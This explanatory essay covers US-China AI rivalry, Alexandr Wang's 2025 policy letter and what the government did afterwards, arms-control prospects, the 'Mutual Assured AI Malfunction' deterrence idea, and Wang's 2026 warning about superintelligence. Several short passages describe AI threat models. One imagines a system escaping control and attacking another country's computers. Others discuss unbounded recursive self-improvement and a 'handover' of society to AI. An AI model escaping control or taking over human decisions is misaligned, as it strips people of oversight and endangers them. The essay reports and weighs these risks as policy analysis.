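Some safety measures avoid this problem. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest treating research on controlling AI in the same way. No country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so America could publish what it learns without slowing its own companies. But this research would be difficult to separate from work that also makes models more capable.

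### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind, even if none of them wants domination. Washington can see its chip export controls as a precaution against a dangerous rival. Beijing may see the same controls as an attempt to hold China down, and as a reason to build more chips and move faster. American officials can then cite that effort as proof that they were right to worry.

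The language of war and racing may add to it. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is a single second-hand remark, but it is consistent with the theory.

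In the worst case, one side attacks because it fears the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. States have fought preventive wars for this reason before. With AI, that could mean cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt that this would happen, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that avoiding such a war is a reason for American restraint even on purely selfish grounds, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging whatever the result.

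This makes "winning" a questionable goal. If a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a rival has most reason to attack just before America gains it. If no such advantage is possible, America would have to stay ahead indefinitely in models, chips, military systems and exports, and a country can lead in one of these while trailing in another. Chinese developers, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, are mostly competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI such as robots, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI.

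### Can arms control work for AI?

Nuclear arms control limited things governments could count, such as missiles and bombers. AI is harder to count because models are easy to copy, and even experts disagree about what a given model can do, as they did over DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two governments trying to enforce a limit on capabilities could have the same disagreement, with far more at stake.

Chips and data centres are easier to observe, so many proposals concentrate on them. But smuggling makes it hard to know how many chips a country has. Better training methods also reduce the hardware a developer needs, as R1 showed. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough to build superintelligence, at which point counting large data centres would no longer suffice. They are also unsure whether either country would accept the monitoring a strict agreement would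 need. They and other specialists in arms control and international relations criticise the race framing in general, not Wang's letter in particular.

In June 2026, Ferguson saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). But Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in Beijing that May to hold talks on AI, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited the United States later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

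Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails", but Trump said afterwards that "we didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that both leaders also wanted humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but that neither government explained how this would work.

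These agreements are modest, but some could work without inspections. If an AI system trained in one country escaped control and attacked computers in the other, a quick warning could stop the victim from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The country sending the warning would have its own reasons to be honest. Exchanging test methods could help both sides find dangerous behaviour, even if neither reveals its best model. The former American officials whom Chow interviewed thought Washington would also learn from talks about China's advances and weaknesses, which gives people who want America to win a reason to support talks too.

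None of this would slow either country. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chip sales to China three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Limits on what companies may train or release would go much further. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology.

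## What has happened since the letter?

The Trump administration moved in Wang's direction on most of his requests, but seldom by the means he had asked for. By early December 2026, the record was as follows:

| Request | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more on compute and data, and outspend China on adoption | Paid for AI-ready scientific data and launched the Genesis Mission | Partly met |
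| Set up a task force to review rules affecting AI workers | Started training schemes and a general search for rules that hinder AI | Partly met |
| Make every agency fully AI-ready by 2027 | Told agencies to adopt AI faster, without that deadline | Not met |
| Plan for the world's cheapest energy within 100 days | Created an energy council and sped up permits for data centres | Partly met |
| Regulate by sector, look for gaps in the rules and test frontier models | Kept a testing centre at NIST and agreed voluntary commitments with companies | Partly met |

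### Spending and data

The budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025 includes a measure very close to Wang's proposal for data spending. It gave the Department of Energy $150 million to have the national laboratories clean and structure their scientific data for AI, and to begin work on "self-improving" AI models for science. That is less than a third of the $500 million Wang wanted in 2023 for early work on federal datasets.

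The Genesis Mission is more ambitious. Trump's order of 24 November 2025 told the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, datasets and AI models in a single platform for scientists, and to show it working on at least one problem within 270 days. This moves federal effort towards compute and data, as Wang asked, but the order provided no dedicated funding. The department relies partly on industry for hardware. A month before the order, it announced that Nvidia and Oracle would build a system with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois.

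The administration also tried to more than halve the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's academic research, though it meant to protect AI research. Congress refused most of the cut. Nobody can say whether the United States has outspent China on AI adoption, because Wang never explained how he counted China's spending.

On 3 April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to name chief AI officers within 60 days and write AI strategies within 180. Its memorandum covered data quality but set no date for making all government data AI-ready. The AI Action Plan, published that July, focused more on access to AI and said every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model should have one. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic were offering their chatbots to the government for $1. But civil servants can use chatbots even if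 their agency's records are in formats that no model can use, so quick adoption is poor evidence of the AI-ready data Wang wanted.

### Workers and electricity

Trump set up a task force on AI education in April 2025, mainly for schools, and the Action Plan added proposals for retraining workers and studying AI's effects on jobs. In September, the White House science office asked the public which federal rules were holding AI back. This review covered regulations affecting AI in general, whereas Wang had wanted one about the workforce.

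Federal labour enforcement became more favourable to Scale after the letter. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that the Labor Department had been investigating the company's pay and working conditions since at least August 2024. In May, it reported that the department had dropped the case. That month the department also stopped applying a stricter 2024 test of who counts as an independent contractor. The change applied to the whole economy, and no public evidence links the letter to either decision. Still, because Scale pays large numbers of contractors, it had more to gain from these decisions than from a school programme.

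Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, the day before Wang's letter asked him to act on energy. On 14 February he formally created the National Energy Dominance Council and gave it 100 days to advise him on raising production. An order in July sped up federal permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power.

Wang's goal was the cheapest energy in the world, and the administration made that harder to achieve. Its emergency declaration counted oil, gas, coal, uranium and flowing water as energy but left out wind and solar, and Trump stopped new offshore wind leases the same day. A government seeking the lowest price would compare costs before excluding any source. Average household electricity prices rose by about 5% in 2025, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. One year of prices is a weak test, because power stations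 take years to build and the cost of fuel and power lines also affects bills.

### Testing and voluntary commitments

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. He kept the AI Safety Institute that NIST had set up under Biden, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on voluntary testing and on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are the kind of work Wang asked NIST to do.

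His request for a "gap analysis" was less successful. In September 2025, the science office inquired about rules to change or remove, but not about places where AI might need new ones.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further than the letter. It is a set of voluntary commitments between Trump and AI companies, called the Accord on Super Intelligence, although the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. How useful the audits are will depend on what the auditors may see and whether a company that fails one has to act on the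 result.

### The programme Wang took to Congress

Wang revised his requests twice in the spring of 2025. Scale AI sent the White House recommendations for the Action Plan under four headings: protect, promote, unleash and innovate. Under "protect", Scale addressed export controls, which the letter had left out, and asked the government to enforce existing controls better and review them before adding more. In his testimony to a House committee on 9 April, Wang replaced "protect" with "dominate", which covered data.

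The main proposal was a National AI Data Reserve, a single store of prepared government data for every agency's AI programmes. Wang told the committee that the Defense Department was already working on its own version. He said agencies had identified more than 1,700 uses for AI, but none had made meaningful progress. He wanted Congress to require each agency to start a large AI agent programme within a year.

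The Genesis Mission's platform resembles the reserve but is for science. In March, Trump had also ordered agencies to share unclassified data with one another, mainly to catch waste and fraud. A single store of data for the whole government would make AI projects easier to start, but it would be a very attractive target for foreign spies. Wang himself had complained about how easily they could steal from private labs.

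Lawmakers received Wang warmly. The Japan Times reported that the Republican congressman Neal Dunn told him, "You're becoming a regular up here." But the Senate was much less receptive to one of his main additions, a single federal standard in place of differing state laws. Wang had complained that state legislators introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024, with inconsistent definitions. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to strip the budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

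That December, Trump took a different approach, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and telling his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. But a president cannot repeal state laws by order, and states continued to act. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California launched a plan for more state oversight, including a way to shut down rogue AI agents, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026).

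Wang got more of what he wanted on exports. He had told the committee that "AI geopolitical swing states" would soon choose between Western and Chinese technology, and that America had let China win the same contest over 5G mobile networks. In July 2025, Trump ordered a programme to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software abroad.

### How much did the letter cause?

The best reason to suspect that Wang had influence is that Michael Kratsios, Scale's former managing director, became Trump's science adviser and was one of the three officials who presented the Action Plan. Kratsios knew Wang's arguments well and was in a position to act on them.

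But Kratsios had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term. In February 2019, two years before Kratsios joined Scale, Trump ordered agencies to give AI researchers better access to federal data and computing power, so Scale may simply have hired someone who already agreed with it.

Many others asked for similar things. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, had done so in December 2024. In OpenAI's submission of 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025) asked for federal rules that would override state laws, faster construction of power and data centres, and more machine-readable government data. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on the Action Plan.

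Some of the policies were also under way by 21 January. Trump had announced an energy council in November 2024, and a week before the letter Biden had ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres. On the day of the letter, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Wang told Albergotti that the new White House was already planning to support new technology aggressively and was asking industry for ideas.

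The Action Plan adopted none of the ideas that were distinctively Wang's, which were the 60/30/10 division of spending, the 2027 deadline and the task force on workforce rules. These ideas are a fairer test of the letter's influence than proposals he shared with others. The government mostly did what a large part of the industry wanted, which looks much more like agreement than influence. Wang may still have changed some minds in private, and the letter could have made existing ideas more urgent. But there is no good evidence that any of the government's policies would have been different if he had not bought the advertisement.

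### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Six weeks after the letter, Wang co-wrote a very different document, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. They opposed a government "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which a congressional commission on China had recommended in November 2024.

They start with how such a project would look from Beijing. If it succeeded, the United States might be able to dominate China, and if the Americans lost control of what they had built, China would suffer along with everyone else. Chinese leaders would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project, and they would have the means, from hacking to attacks on data centres. The original Manhattan Project depended on secrecy, but huge data centres are hard to hide.

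The authors thought the same logic applied to every country, because a state that expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for sole control of superintelligence has little reason to make one. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and wanted governments to make the threat of sabotage clear enough to deter such bids. They also wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and to compete with China through chip manufacturing and military technology.

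The main objection is that nobody knows what would trigger the sabotage. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a decisive advance in algorithms might be invisible from outside. A nervous government could attack an ordinary commercial data centre, or wait too long. Sabotage might also achieve little, because researchers keep their knowledge and can copy a model elsewhere. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation worried that a policy of preventive sabotage could make conflict more likely.

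Whether the strategy contradicts the letter depends on what Wang meant by winning. If he meant better products, cheaper power and a stronger army, the two are consistent, because the strategy recommends competing in those ways. If he meant a lead that China could never recover from, he recommended something in January that he called dangerous in March. In April he told the House about a "neck-and-neck race" and how to win it, but he did not clarify what he meant by winning.

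### Meta and the essay of November 2026

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang left to become Meta's first chief AI officer and lead its Superintelligence Labs. He went from selling data to companies building frontier models to building the models at Meta, which expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026.

On 22 November 2026, Wang published an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving". Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and wrote it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, called building an atomic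 bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. He concluded that models will clearly be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" (Lichtenberg, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, 2026).

The proof alone does not establish that conclusion. A computer can check a proof line by line, but an AI researcher often has to run an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea works. Wang partly conceded this when he listed the remaining obstacles as specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He did not expect these obstacles to last long, and said what people did over the next year would matter greatly.

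He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without limit. He was equally doubtful that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, however it came about, including through self-improvement with limits. He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe.

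This is hard to reconcile with his employer's plans. In August, Mark Zuckerberg had written that the best path was "delivering superintelligence to everyone", and that he was surprised by how much AI developers talk about doom. Giving everyone access might prevent one company from holding all the power, but it would not help if nobody could control the systems.

The essay got more than 8 million views in half a day. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it madness and wanted elected officials to stop the labs. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings it would take. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, used it to argue for pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. She co-sponsors a bill to do so, which would also freeze work on large models until a new federal department had written safety rules,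 according to *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026).

Wang had not called for a ban or a halt. He replied to Favreau that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He also cited Zuckerberg's proposal that all labs use most of their compute to serve customers, and less for AI that improves itself. If the labs kept to it, the proposal would slow the self-improvement that worries Wang. It would also suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve.

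Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, made a broader objection to people who reject a handover. In *AI #197*, he wrote that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan" (Mowshowitz, 2026). Once a superintelligence exists, companies and governments that let it make decisions may outcompete those that don't, so good intentions would not be enough to keep people in charge. Wang's essay is open to the same criticism, although Mowshowitz was writing about the general debate. Wang asked the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions", and his main examples were a delayed product and a voluntary proposal from his own company.

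In the passages quoted in the press, Wang does not mention China, and he neither repeats nor withdraws the claim that America must win. In January 2025 he put American leadership above safety, but by November 2026 he wanted work on safety to be as urgent as work on more capable models, Faisal reported, and he doubted that anyone could control the most powerful models. If he is right, a country could reach superintelligence first and still lose control of it.

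His appeal to the whole industry would also have to reach China. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In mid-November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. Wang now shares this fear, but American labs are unlikely to hold back for long if Chinese labs do not, and Wang's slogan gives neither side a reason to hold back first.
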